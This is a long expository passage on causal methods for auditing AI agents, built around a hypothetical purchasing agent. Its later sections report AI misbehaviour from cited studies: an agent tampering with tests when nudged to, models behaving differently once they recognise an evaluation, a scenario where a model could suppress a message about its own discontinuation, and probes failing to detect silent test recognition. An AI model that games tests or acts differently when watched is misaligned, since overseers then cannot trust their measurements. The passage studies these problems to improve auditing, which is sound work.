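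A small example shows why the number of interventions grows. Suppose a hidden state influences both an agent's stated reason and its choice, three two-valued factors influence the reason, and three others influence the choice. The six factors have 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Suppose also that two such agents behave identically in 63 of them, with the reason and the choice acting like independent coin flips. In the remaining combination, the reason and the choice always match for one agent and always differ for the other. An auditor can tell the agents apart only by trying that combination without fixing the reason or the choice. If the auditor fixes the reason, the choice is a coin flip for both agents.

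A sequential design doesn't help, because results from the other 63 combinations don't show where the difference lies. The same bound applies to deciding whether two agents with the same graph behave alike. Without the hidden state, the auditor could study the reason and the choice separately, with eight combinations each. Flipping a coin for each of the six factors covers all 64 combinations in a single experiment, but each combination then gets only one run in 64.

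Acharya and colleagues also bound the number of runs. For their learning method, the number per intervention grows roughly as n²/ε⁴, where ε is the largest acceptable error in the predicted probabilities. Halving the error therefore takes about 16 times as many runs.

### Feedback loops

On a live marketplace, sales can earn a product a best-seller claim, which can bring more sales. Causal graphs without cycles cannot represent this. Xu and Zhang study graphs with both cycles and hidden causes. They group variables that all influence one another, directly or through others, and arrange the groups in layers so that causes come before their effects.

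Suppose sixteen variables form four loops of four, one per layer. According to an earlier result that the paper cites, finding the arrows without hidden causes can take at least four experiments, the number of variables in the largest loop, with at least three variables set in each experiment. With hidden causes, the worst case is the sum of the sizes of the largest loops in each layer, or 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 experiments, and at least one of them has to set fifteen variables.

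The formula also covers graphs without loops, in which every group has one member. For sixteen variables in sixteen layers, it again gives sixteen experiments, the same number as the simple method uses. This bound holds for any collection of experiments that the auditor analyses with independence tests, so choosing the experiments one after another can't reduce the number needed. But it assumes that loops are possible and that every pair of variables shares a hidden cause, which is much more hidden influence than an auditor would normally expect.

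Xu and Zhang's method finds all the arrows and every hidden cause except those shared by two variables that directly influence each other. The do-see test fails for such a pair because, if y also influences x, seeing x and setting x give different results even when nothing is hidden.

### When some runs are missing

*Selection* occurs when the data include only runs that meet some condition, such as those in which the agent completed an order. Unlike hidden causes, selection can mislead an auditor who has randomised every factor, because it happens after the randomisation.

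Suppose the agent's choice of supplier depends on delivery time, which the log doesn't record, and not on price. Alder delivers quickly in half of the runs and slowly in the other half. The agent picks Alder in 80% of the quick runs and 20% of the slow ones, but it abandons the order if Alder is both slow and more expensive. Among completed orders, Alder's share is 50% when Alder is cheaper. When Alder is more expensive, only the runs with quick delivery remain, so its share is 80%, and a higher price seems to raise Alder's share by 30 points.

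Hou, Park and Li (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables*, examine selection and hidden causes together, with interventions on one variable at a time. They prove that intervening on every recorded variable is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. Sixteen variables therefore require up to sixteen interventions, one more than without hidden causes or selection.

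However, the auditor learns less from them. The result is a *maximal ancestral graph*, which links two variables whenever no comparison among the recorded data can make them independent. A link may represent an arrow, a hidden cause, selection or a mixture of these. For n variables, the method needs at most 2.5 × n² statistical tests, or 640 for sixteen variables. No method can guarantee success with fewer than n(n − 1)/2 tests, or 120 for sixteen variables. Earlier methods could need exponentially many tests, and because each test depended on the results of previous ones, early mistakes spread.

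The interventions in Hou and colleagues' method also don't have to fix a variable's value. For example, an auditor who can influence suppliers' prices on a marketplace but not dictate them could run a discount campaign that makes low prices more common. They developed the method for genetic experiments, where cells that die or fail quality checks drop out of the data.

An auditor who controls the test environment can more simply keep every run and record an abandoned order as a third outcome alongside Alder and Birch. Losing runs to faults in outside infrastructure, as happened in the UK institute's experiment, is probably harmless. Losing them to a time limit would be more worrying, because runs in which the agent hesitates between suppliers are likely to take longest.

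## Agents that remember, act over many steps or change their policy

Most of the methods so far assume that each run starts afresh, contains one decision and leaves the agent unchanged. But a purchasing agent may keep notes on suppliers between orders, take a dozen steps before buying anything, and change its habits when the company changes what it rewards. An *adapting agent* is one whose behaviour changes because of earlier runs, new incentives or the audit itself. This differs from a sequential design, in which the auditor adapts and the agent may stay the same.

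### Memory between runs

Suppose the purchasing agent tends to return to the supplier it used last. It picks Alder with probability 25%, plus 10 percentage points if the "top choice" badge is present, plus 40 points if its previous order went to Alder. A badge then raises the probability of choosing Alder by 10 points in the run where it appears, 4 points in the next run, 1.6 in the one after, and so on. Experimenters call this effect on later runs *carry-over*, and how it changes the results depends on the order of the runs.

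| Order of the runs | Estimated effect of the badge |
|---|---|
| A long block with the badge, then a long block without it | 16.7 points |
| A coin flip before each run | 10 points |
| The badge in every second run | 7.1 points |

In the long blocks, Alder's share settles at 58.3% with the badge and 41.7% without it, because each purchase of Alder makes another more likely. When the badge alternates, every run with a badge follows one without, so carry-over reduces the badge's measured effect. The coin flip removes this bias because it makes the current badge independent of everything the agent remembers.

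The figure of 16.7 points is correct if Alder keeps its badge permanently, since 10 + 4 + 1.6 + … comes to 16.7. The badge's effect on a single order is 10 points. The 7.1 figure would be of little use to any company.

The auditor can estimate both useful figures from the coin-flip runs by comparing runs by both the previous and the current badge. But detecting a 4-point carry-over takes about 4,900 runs by the earlier sample-size formula. Treating the memory as another factor takes fewer runs. The auditor writes Alder or Birch at random into the agent's record of its last order and sees whether the choice changes. This effect is 40 points, so about 50 runs are enough to detect it.

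Resetting the agent before each run also removes carry-over, but an agent with an empty memory may behave differently from one that has worked for a company for months. The auditor can instead start each run from a copy of the memory saved during real use. Several copies are better than one, just as several wordings are, because the badge may affect the agent's choice only when its memory contains no firm opinion of Alder.

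Déletang and colleagues had an unusually convenient set-up, in which each step of a game was a fixed function of the previous state and a random seed, so the same seed always reproduced the same run. Their simulator could reset a run, rewind it to any point, change something there and start a new branch. An auditor of a commercial agent can often replay a saved conversation up to some step, but may not control the randomness after it. The marketplace may also store past orders and use them to arrange the page, in which case resetting the agent alone won't restore the original conditions.

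### Finding where an agent keeps information

To reset an agent, the auditor has to know where the agent keeps information. Another of Déletang and colleagues' six cases shows how to find out. The agent starts in a T-shaped maze next to a patch of grass or sand that indicates which end holds the reward. It then walks up a wide corridor. Because it can see only one tile around itself, the cue is out of sight by the time it has to turn.

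Agent a has an internal memory. Agent b is a network with no memory, yet it reaches the correct end in about 98% of ordinary runs. The researchers suspected that agent b used its position as a reminder, keeping to one wall after grass and to the other after sand. To test this, they let each agent see the cue and walk three steps, pushed it to the opposite wall and let it continue.

| Probability of reaching the correct end | Agent a | Agent b |
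|---|---|---|
| Reward on the left, no push | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Reward on the right, no push | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| Reward on the left, pushed to the right wall | 0.996 | 0.107 |
| Reward on the right, pushed to the left wall | 0.996 | 0.004 |

Agent a crossed back to the correct side, but agent b nearly always continued along the new wall to the wrong end. In the causal graph, agent b's cue affects its final turn only through its position, while agent a's cue also has a direct arrow to the turn.

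An auditor can make the same kind of change midway through a purchase. If the agent saves its preferred supplier to a file, the auditor can replace that name with another supplier's before the agent reads the file again. If the agent then orders from the other supplier, it relies on the file. If it keeps its original choice, it may have another record, such as the conversation so far, or it may have compared the suppliers again. Blocking access to the product pages after the swap would distinguish between these two explanations.

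### A coin flip at every step

An intervention midway through a run can change everything the agent does afterwards, so its effect depends on what the auditor does later. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, designed experiments for this situation. In most of them, an agent proposes to use a tool, for example to cancel a customer's order, and a stronger model may review the proposal before the agent carries it out. A separate coin flip decides whether each proposal is reviewed, so a run with eight proposals provides eight randomised comparisons. The design builds on *micro-randomised trials* from health research.

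Earlier reviews can influence which proposals the agent makes later, but each new coin flip is independent of everything before it. The researchers can therefore compare reviewed and unreviewed proposals within any group defined by information from before the flip, such as all proposed cancellations. Using a group defined by what happened after the flip, such as all completed cancellations, would bring back the selection problem.

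Let H_t be everything recorded before the coin flip at step t, and let π be the rule for reviews after that step. The effect of one review is

b(h; π) = E[Y_t(1; π) − Y_t(0; π) | H_t = h],

where Y_t(1; π) is the final outcome with a review at step t, and Y_t(0; π) is the outcome without one. Sawarni and colleagues use two versions of π. In one, later reviews continue at random. In the other, there are no later reviews.

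A company usually wants to know the gain from a *policy*, such as reviewing every proposed cancellation and nothing else, compared with never reviewing. Adding up the effects at single steps does not give this gain. Suppose an agent takes three steps and sometimes makes a mistake that a review at any step would catch. It succeeds in 60% of runs without reviews and in 80% of runs with one or more. Reviewing any single step therefore raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. These three effects add up to 60 points, but reviewing all three steps raises the rate by only 20.

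| Average effect of one review, in points | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later reviews stay random | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| No later reviews | 20 | 10 | 5 | 35 |

Reviewing all three steps raises success by 20 points, which matches neither sum. When later reviews are random, a review at step 1 makes a difference only if neither step 2 nor step 3 is reviewed, which happens a quarter of the time. When no reviews follow, a review at step 1 always makes a difference, but a review at step 2 helps only if step 1 was not reviewed. Reviews can also change the number of steps. For example, stopping an agent from cancelling the wrong order may prevent several further calls to try to repair the damage.

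The effects do combine correctly if the auditor starts from the random runs and corrects each step in turn. The success rate under a policy π is

V(π) = E[Y + Σ_t (π(H_t) − A_t) × b(H_t; π)],

where A_t is 1 if a review took place at step t, and π(H_t) is 1 if the policy calls for one. In the example, random reviews give a success rate of 77.5%. To find the rate without reviews, the formula subtracts 20 points for the first review in each run that had any. Seven runs in eight had at least one, so the result is 77.5 − 17.5 = 60%. To find the rate with a review at every step, it adds 20 points for the one run in eight that had none, which gives 80%.

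Estimating b is simplest when later reviews stay random, because the data already contain the right comparison. The researchers also predicted each run's outcome from its history, which reduces noise. Since they know each review had a probability of ½, poor predictions make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. The other quantities are harder to estimate because few runs follow a given policy. With ten eligible steps, only one run in 1,024 has no reviews. Sawarni and colleagues therefore assume that the effect of a review is a weighted sum of recorded features, such as the proposed tool and whether an earlier call failed. If that assumption is wrong, the confidence intervals may be wrong too.

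### What the step-by-step experiments found

In a simulated shop, Sawarni and colleagues ran 228 customer-service tasks ten times with each of two agents, or 2,280 runs per agent, using GPT-6 Luna as the reviewer. For the agent based on GPT-5 nano, reviewing order cancellations and item changes clearly increased success, but the effect of reviewing payment changes was uncertain. For the agent based on Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing requests to look something up had almost no effect on average, but reviewing requests for a customer's account details helped.

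The researchers also checked their policy calculations by testing nine policies directly on the GPT-5 nano agent, with 456 new runs each. Both these tests and the calculations from the original 2,280 randomised runs found a gain for all nine policies, and the direct estimate fell within the calculated interval for eight of them. The direct tests took 4,104 runs in total, so reusing the randomised runs saved nearly half, and the same data can be used to evaluate further policies.

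In a second setting, a simulated phone assistant, the researchers had 3,096 runs per agent and divided the proposals into 49 overlapping groups. Reviewing calls that involved times and calculations raised GPT-5 nano's score by 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, reviewing calls to a tool that builds timestamps raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). The second interval implies a p-value of about 0.02, which would not be significant after correcting for 49 tests. Sawarni and colleagues recommend treating such results as candidates for a new experiment.

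They also used the design to find when an agent is easiest to mislead. An agent based on Qwen3.5 Flash had up to six attempts at a programming problem, and some problems had contradictory tests that no honest solution could pass. After each of the first five failures, a coin flip decided whether the agent received a neutral note or one encouraging it to tamper with the tests. They analyzed 1,218 runs.

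| When the agent received the note | Increase in rule violations, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After the first failure | 3.3 | 0.6 to 6.1 |
| After the fifth failure | 9.4 | 2.9 to 15.9 |
| With fewer than 50% of tests passing | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| With at least 80% but not all passing | 5.7 | 2.3 to 9.2 |

The coin flips show that the note caused violations, but not that running out of attempts made the agent more susceptible. Only runs that failed five times reach the last attempt, and these probably include more of the contradictory problems. The intervals for the first and fifth failures also overlap. The difference between low and high progress is statistically clearer, but nobody randomised how many tests passed either.

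An auditor of the purchasing agent could use the same design by flipping a coin to decide whether the badge appears each time the agent loads a page that lists Alder. This would show whether the badge matters more when the agent draws up a shortlist or when it is about to order. The design still assumes that one run does not influence another, so an agent with a lasting memory needs to be reset between runs. The agents in these experiments were fairly small models, and stronger ones may gain less from reviews.

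### Changing the rules instead of the values

An agent that learns from its results can also change its policy when its actions start to have different consequences. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, make this the definition of an agent: a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability

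0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and choosing left with probability 0.30.

Suppose the mouse has learned to go right, and an experimenter moves the cheese to the left in a single run. If the mouse learns only from earlier runs, it still goes right, and the cheese's location seems to have no influence on its choice. If the experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left in 90% of all runs and lets the mouse learn, the mouse switches to going left. It also switches if the ice reverses 75% of its moves. If both rules change, right is again the better choice, so the experimenter has to change one rule at a time to see its effect.

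Kenton and colleagues therefore give every ordinary variable a *mechanism variable*, which stands for the rule that determines the ordinary variable's value. The mouse's world has three ordinary variables (its choice, position and reward), so adding a mechanism variable for each makes six. The experimenter finds the arrows among them by the simple method of setting every variable but one.

Six variables form 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs to test, in six experiments. With two settings per variable, each experiment has 2⁵ = 32 combinations, which makes 192 across all six. The experimenter can skip many of these, because a value set in one run cannot affect a rule that the mouse has already learned. Four combinations of ice and cheese rules are enough to find out what influences the mouse's rule. But the mouse has to relearn under each combination, so if relearning takes 500 runs, this part alone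 takes 2,000.

Further tests identify the mouse's goal. In the first, the experimenter makes the reward independent of the mouse's position. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. In the second, the experimenter makes the position independent of the mouse's choice. The mouse then stops adapting to where the cheese usually is, because its choice no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The algorithm therefore labels the left-or-right choice a decision and the reward its goal. Two arrows lead into the mouse's rule, and each needs at most two such tests, so labelling them adds at most four tests to the original 30.

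For the purchasing agent, sixteen variables and sixteen rules would form 32 × 31 = 992 ordered pairs. Kenton and colleagues note that their procedure is not the most efficient, and that standard discovery methods could replace it for the ordinary variables. Their proof that it finds the correct goals assumes that the agent makes the best possible choice after every change of rules, which a real agent may not do.

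Many deployed agents do not learn from their orders. Kenton and colleagues compare them to a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold, although its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. By their definition, a trained policy that no longer changes is generally not an agent, but the policy together with its training process is. To find the goals behind a frozen policy this way, the auditor may have to retrain it under different rules.

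With a language model, it may be enough to describe the new rule in the instructions, for example by telling the agent that Alder's discounts no longer apply at checkout. But this also weakens the distinction between rules and values. In a comment on the online summary of *Discovering Agents*, a reader objected that an agent capable of reflection can change its policy after a single event. If an auditor makes one of Alder's discounts fail at checkout, meaning to change a value in one run, such an agent may distrust all of Alder's discounts from then on, in which case the auditor has changed the agent's rule.

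### Recovering what an agent has learned about the world

An agent that adapts well to new conditions must know something about how its world works, and its choices can reveal what it knows. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove this in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* for an agent that makes the best choice after any change to the variables in its environment. An observer who knows the payoffs needs only the agent's choices to recover the causal graph of everything that influences the payoff, along with all the probabilities.

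The method looks for the point at which the agent is indifferent. Suppose an order from Alder is worth 6 more to the company than one from Birch if Alder delivers on time, and 4 less if Alder is late. The auditor wants to find the probability p that a port strike makes Alder late, without observing any deliveries. The auditor tells the agent that there will be a strike with probability q, and that otherwise someone will guarantee that Alder delivers on time. Alder's expected advantage over Birch is then

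q × [6(1 − p) − 4p] + (1 − q) × 6 = 6 − 10pq.

The agent should pick Alder when q is small and Birch when q is large. If it switches at q = 0.75, then p = 0.6/0.75 = 0.8. A similar question about orders without a strike might give a probability of 0.1. The difference between the two probabilities means the agent's policy reflects an arrow from strikes to late deliveries.

The paper's algorithm finds the switching point by drawing values of q at random and counting how often the agent makes each choice. After 1,000 draws, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. If the agent is consistent, a binary search would locate the switching point to within 0.1 percentage points in ten questions.

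Real agents make mistakes. Richens and Everitt prove that when an agent's losses are small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to them. In the example, an agent allowed to lose up to 0.4 units of expected payoff could switch anywhere between q = 0.70 and q = 0.80, so the auditor could infer any p between 0.75 and 0.86. Halving the permitted loss roughly halves that range. The recovered graph may also miss weak causal links.

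The theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to every variable in its environment, which is a demanding condition. It also has exceptions, such as a variable that affects the spread of the payoff but not its average, though these require finely tuned probabilities.

Another condition, *no mediation*, is that the agent's decision must not affect anything in the environment that in turn affects the payoff. Predicting whether Alder will be late meets this condition, but placing an order so large that it overloads Alder's warehouse does not. Richens and Everitt expected the result to hold without this condition, because it mainly simplifies their proofs.

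*Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) summarises work by Ceriscioli and Mohan that removes the restriction by extending the framework to mediated tasks and sequences of decisions. In one mediated task, a smart sprinkler is rewarded for a moist lawn and penalised for wasted water. Its decision affects the moisture, which then affects the payoff. How much of the graph an auditor can recover depends on the type of task, the quality of the agent's decisions and what the auditor already knows. Algorithms that scale to larger problems are still a goal of this research.

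### Learning from either-or goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, take a different approach to agents that act over many steps. They give the agent a series of goals and look only at its first action. Suppose Alder confirms 80% of orders within an hour, and the auditor wants to know whether the agent has learned this. The auditor offers it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

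- take action a first, then place 100 orders with Alder and get at most k quick confirmations
- take action b first, then place 100 orders with Alder and get more than k.

The first action commits the agent to one of these, so it shows which one the agent treats as more likely to succeed. A perfect agent switches from b to a when k is close to 80, and the auditor concludes that the probability is about 0.8. Trying every value of k takes about 100 questions, while a binary search takes about seven if the answers are consistent. The auditor can stop each run after the first action.

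The proof assumes that the agent observes its surroundings fully, always acts the same way in the same situation, and achieves every goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. The error in an estimated probability P is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. A goal with 100 orders has 201 subgoals: the first action, then an order and a result each time. For P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 4.2 percentage points, and using four times as many orders halves it. But for an event with a probability of 1%, the limit is also about one point, so the agent may have no idea that the event can happen.

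This covers only one transition probability, and an environment with five states and two actions has 5 × 2 × 5 = 50, each needing its own series of questions. Richens and colleagues also prove that no procedure can put any useful limit on the error if the agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to agents that see only part of their surroundings. In a fully observed environment, random choices raise the limit in the example from 4.2 to 6.6 points, and the proof requires δ to be below ½. Cifuentes also shows that an agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed. With this smaller set of goals, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the original 1/√n.

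### What an agent knows and what drives its choice

These methods recover the agent's picture of the world, not the causes of its choices. In the strike example, the arrow runs from strikes to late deliveries. But the agent may not take strikes into account when it places an ordinary order, for example because it never learns that there is a strike or because its instructions tell it to buy from whichever supplier is cheaper.

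The auditor also had to know the payoffs to recover the agent's beliefs. An agent that switches at q = 0.75 might believe that a strike makes Alder late 80% of the time and count a late delivery as 4 units worse than buying from Birch. Or it might believe that a strike always makes Alder late and count a late delivery as only 2 units worse. Both agents would make the same choice as each other at every value of q. Richens and colleagues explain that other methods instead infer an agent's goals from its behaviour and a model of the world. An auditor who knows neither the goals nor the beliefs cannot recover both from these choices.

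In the grass-sand maze, the pill's location determined the reward, but agent A based its choice on the floor. It did not adapt when the researchers moved the pill, so these theorems do not imply that it had learned how the pill affected the reward.

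## Agents that recognise they are being tested

An agent with a fixed policy and no memory can still behave differently in an audit than at work if it notices signs that the orders are not real. *Test recognition*, which researchers usually call *evaluation awareness*, means that the agent treats its situation as a test, whether or not it says so. An agent that recognises a test may choose more carefully than usual, in which case the audit measures causes that operate only in tests.

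### Recognition in the causal graph

The general set-up of the audit influences whether the agent recognises that it is being tested, for example through supplier names that sound invented. Each factor may also influence this recognition, which in turn influences the agent's choice. Randomising the factors does not remove these influences, because recognition comes after the factors have been set.

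Suppose the expert recommendation affects the agent only by sometimes making the page look staged. The agent picks Alder in 60% of the runs it believes are real orders and in 30% of those it recognises as tests. The recommendation raises the share of runs it recognises as tests from 20% to 60%. Alder's share is then 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54% without the recommendation and 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 30 = 42% with it. The audit would show Alder losing 12 percentage points, a loss that would not occur on real orders, where the agent suspects nothing.

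The opposite error makes a factor look harmless. Suppose a sponsored label adds 10 points on real orders, but the agent ignores labels whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises every audit run as a test, the label will appear to have no effect.

One formula covers both errors. Let q₀ and q₁ be the shares of runs the agent recognises without and with the factor. Let δ_u be the factor's effect in unrecognised runs, δ_r its effect in recognised runs, and g the effect of recognition on Alder's share when the factor is absent. If nothing hidden influences both recognition and the choice, then

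measured effect = (1 − q₁)δ_u + q₁δ_r + (q₁ − q₀)g.

For the recommendation, only the last term is nonzero, and it equals 0.4 × (−30) = −12. For the label, q₀ and q₁ are both 1 and δ_r is zero, so the whole expression is zero.

### Two agents that recognised tests cannot tell apart

Suppose two agents respond identically to every combination of the fifteen factors when they recognise a test, but on real orders one follows sponsored labels and the other ignores them. If both recognise every run as a test, they choose Alder and Birch with the same probabilities in each experiment. More runs therefore cannot distinguish the agents, and neither can a sequential design, because the earlier results that guide it also have the same probabilities for both.

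Any rule for deciding which agent the auditor has will therefore return "follows labels" with the same probability, v, for both agents. The rule is wrong with probability 1 − v when the agent follows labels and v when it ignores them. These two probabilities add up to 1, so no rule can have an error rate below 50% for both agents, which is the rate the auditor would get by flipping a coin.

This argument shows a limit on what behaviour can prove in tests that the agent recognises, but it does not show that any existing agent behaves this way. It does not apply if the agent fails to recognise some runs as tests, or if the auditor has other evidence, such as records of real orders.

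### When the agent recognises only some runs

Suppose the agent recognises a share q of the runs as tests, the factor does not change that share, and the factor has no effect in recognised runs. The measured effect is then (1 − q)δ, where δ is the effect on real orders. The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the measured effect, so that number grows by a factor of 1/(1 − q)². The table starts from the 784 runs that a 10-point effect normally requires.

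| Share of runs recognised | Measured effect, in points | Runs needed | Runs needed if the auditor can discard recognised ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 784 | 784 |
| 20% | 8 | 1,225 | 980 |
| 50% | 5 | 3,136 | 1,568 |
| 90% | 1 | 78,400 | 7,840 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 7,840,000 | 78,400 |

The last column shows how much it would help to know which runs the agent recognised as tests. But discarding those runs is safe only if the factor does not influence recognition. Otherwise, discarding them creates the selection problem described earlier.

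The calculation also assumes that Alder's share stays near 50% and that the factor has the same effect in unrecognised runs as on real orders. The second assumption could fail if the agent mistakes only the most ordinary test pages for real ones and the label's effect on those pages differs from its effect on others.

### What changes recognition

The UK institute's twelve-factor experiment estimates how strongly factors influence whether a model recognises a test. Järviniemi and colleagues had GPT-5 scan a sample of transcripts for any sign that a model suspected a test. Claude Opus 4.5 expressed at least a suspicion in 30% of 6,794 transcripts and seemed convinced in 5%. The few positive results for models from other developers were mistaken or ambiguous.

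The researchers then fitted their logistic model to recognition in the three Claude 4.5 models. They expected goal conflicts and threats to have large effects, because the scenarios often discussed these at length, but they changed the odds of recognition by a factor of about two or less. Signs that a human would review the model's actions had effects of similar size.

A factor that only doubles the odds of the agent recognising a test can still mislead an auditor. Doubling the odds raises recognition from 30% to 46%. If recognition lowers Alder's share by 30 points, the factor will seem to lower it by about 5 points. An apparent effect of 20 points would need another explanation.

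How often agents voiced suspicion that they were being tested depended much more on the environment than on any single factor. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 2% of transcripts from the environment where it could suppress a message about its own discontinuation, and in 69% of transcripts from an email scenario adapted from a published safety test.

These figures count only what the models wrote. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) calls such rates a lower bound and cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK institute. When the institute asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet the rate of mentioning a test unprompted fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. An auditor who read only the transcripts would have concluded that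 the newer model recognised fewer tests.

The auditor's writing style can also affect whether a model recognises a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that prompts written in the style of AI researchers made models 13% to 27% more likely to indicate that they were in an evaluation. Telling the models in the system prompt that they were talking to real users did not convince them.

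### Telling the agent that it is in a test

A direct way to measure the effect of recognition is to announce the test in some runs, chosen at random. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions such as how many spots all living giraffes have. The user adds that an estimate on one side of a threshold will lead to a donation to a good cause, and an estimate on the other side will lead to a donation to a bad cause. The factor, which side leads to the good cause, should not affect the estimate, but most models shifted their estimates towards the good cause.

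When the researchers added a sentence saying that the prompt was a test of the model's behaviour, the shift almost disappeared in Claude Opus 4.7. They take this as evidence that the models had not already been treating the question as a test, because if they had, the sentence would have changed little. An auditor who always told the model it was being tested would have missed nearly all of the donation's influence on Opus 4.7.

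That result fits the assumption that a factor has no effect in recognised runs, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's result does not. With the announcement, its estimates shifted towards the bad cause, perhaps because it overcorrected. Such a reversal can cancel a factor's average effect, so that no number of runs will reveal it. For example, if a label adds 10 points in unrecognised runs and subtracts 5 in recognised ones, its average effect is zero when the agent recognises two thirds of the runs.

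The announcement may also have acted as an instruction to be careful, apart from what it implied about the situation. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) separated some of these possibilities. They gave four open-weight models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages, sending each request with no added note and with each of four notes. The theorists would count this as one experiment on a single factor with five settings, repeated on each model. The table shows how much more often the models refused with each note than with none.

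| Added note | Harmful requests, in points | Harmless requests, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Responses are logged to improve the service | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| A safety team reviews the logged responses | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| A machine-style tag marks a safety evaluation | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| The conversation is a scored safety evaluation | +13.8 | +3.9 |

The first two notes both mention logging, and neither contains the word "test" or "evaluation", so the 4.6-point difference between them for harmful requests (95% interval 3.6 to 5.7) comes from the mention of a safety review. For the purchasing agent, this suggests wording the notice about the manager as an ordinary business check, because a notice that mentioned AI safety would combine two factors, being watched and being tested.

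Announcing a test does not always change behaviour this much. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) examined company purchasing in which some models wrote notes about what the company had authorised and others acted on those notes. Telling the note-writing models "You are currently being evaluated" lowered the average rate of legitimate actions by 0.69 points and raised the number of unauthorised actions avoided by 0.07. Giving the same statement to the models that acted on the notes had even smaller effects. These averages hide differences between models, so a particular purchasing agent might still respond to such a statement.

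All of these experiments measure the effect of telling an agent that it is being tested. An agent that works this out for itself may be less certain of it, or may have a different idea of what the test is for.

### Looking for recognition inside the model

If an agent does not say that it suspects a test, the auditor could look for signs of recognition in its *activations*, the numbers that a neural network computes as it processes text. A common tool is the *linear probe*, a weighted sum of activations whose weights researchers choose to separate two kinds of text. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that probes could separate test prompts from real-world ones in Llama-3.3-70B. The probes also classified existing safety tests as tests, which suggests that those tests already looked artificial to the model.

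Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar internal distinction in six open-weight models. But a probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it recognised a test.

A probe could be detecting silent recognition of a test, or only that benchmark questions are written differently from users' messages. To distinguish the two, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer when it recognised a test, but not to mention the test in its reasoning. They then tried ten probes and two other kinds of method on the model's activations from before the sign appeared. None reliably identified the runs in which the model had recognised the test. The researchers consider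 this an easy case, because the model relied on conspicuous cues. An auditor therefore cannot yet use these methods to sort runs by whether the model recognised the test, as the last column of the dilution table would require.

Probe scores also depend on the wording of the example prompts used to build the probe. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) varied this wording and found that it could determine whether larger models appeared more or less aware of tests than smaller ones. The remedy, as with the wording of a page feature, is to average over many versions of the prompts.

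Some researchers change a model's activations to suppress its recognition of tests. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), Feng, Minegishi and colleagues identified the 5,000 neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of a model's reasoning. They then fixed each neuron at its average level in the sentences that didn't mention a test. Before this change, models mentioned a test in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Afterwards, they did so in at most 1.4%.

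In one model, QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests also fell, but the loss of the written mentions explained only 4–10% of that drop. The same neurons also contributed directly to refusal, and preserving this contribution restored about half of the lost refusals. The intervention was thus off-target, because it changed refusal along with recognition, and we cannot tell from the drop in refusals how much recognition matters.

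### The dispute over how much recognition changes behaviour

In *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (2026), Aranguri and Bloom argue that recognising a test makes models look safer than they are. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff disagree in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* (2026). According to Donnelly and colleagues, the first paper found that models that mention a test often behave more safely, and the second found that inserting or removing such mentions had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

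The first finding is a correlation, which a hidden common cause could produce. Suppose half of a set of harmful requests are blatant and half are mild. A model refuses 90% of the blatant ones and 30% of the mild ones, whether or not it suspects a test. It mentions a test in 40% of blatant cases and 10% of mild ones. Blatant requests then make up 80% of the runs with a mention and 40% of the others, so the model refuses in 78% of the runs with a mention and 54% of the rest. The 24-point gap comes entirely from the mix of requests, and recognition has no effect. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found more refusals both when models thought they were in a safety test and when they thought it was a test of ability. The paper likewise describes the link as correlational, because recognition varies from prompt to prompt.

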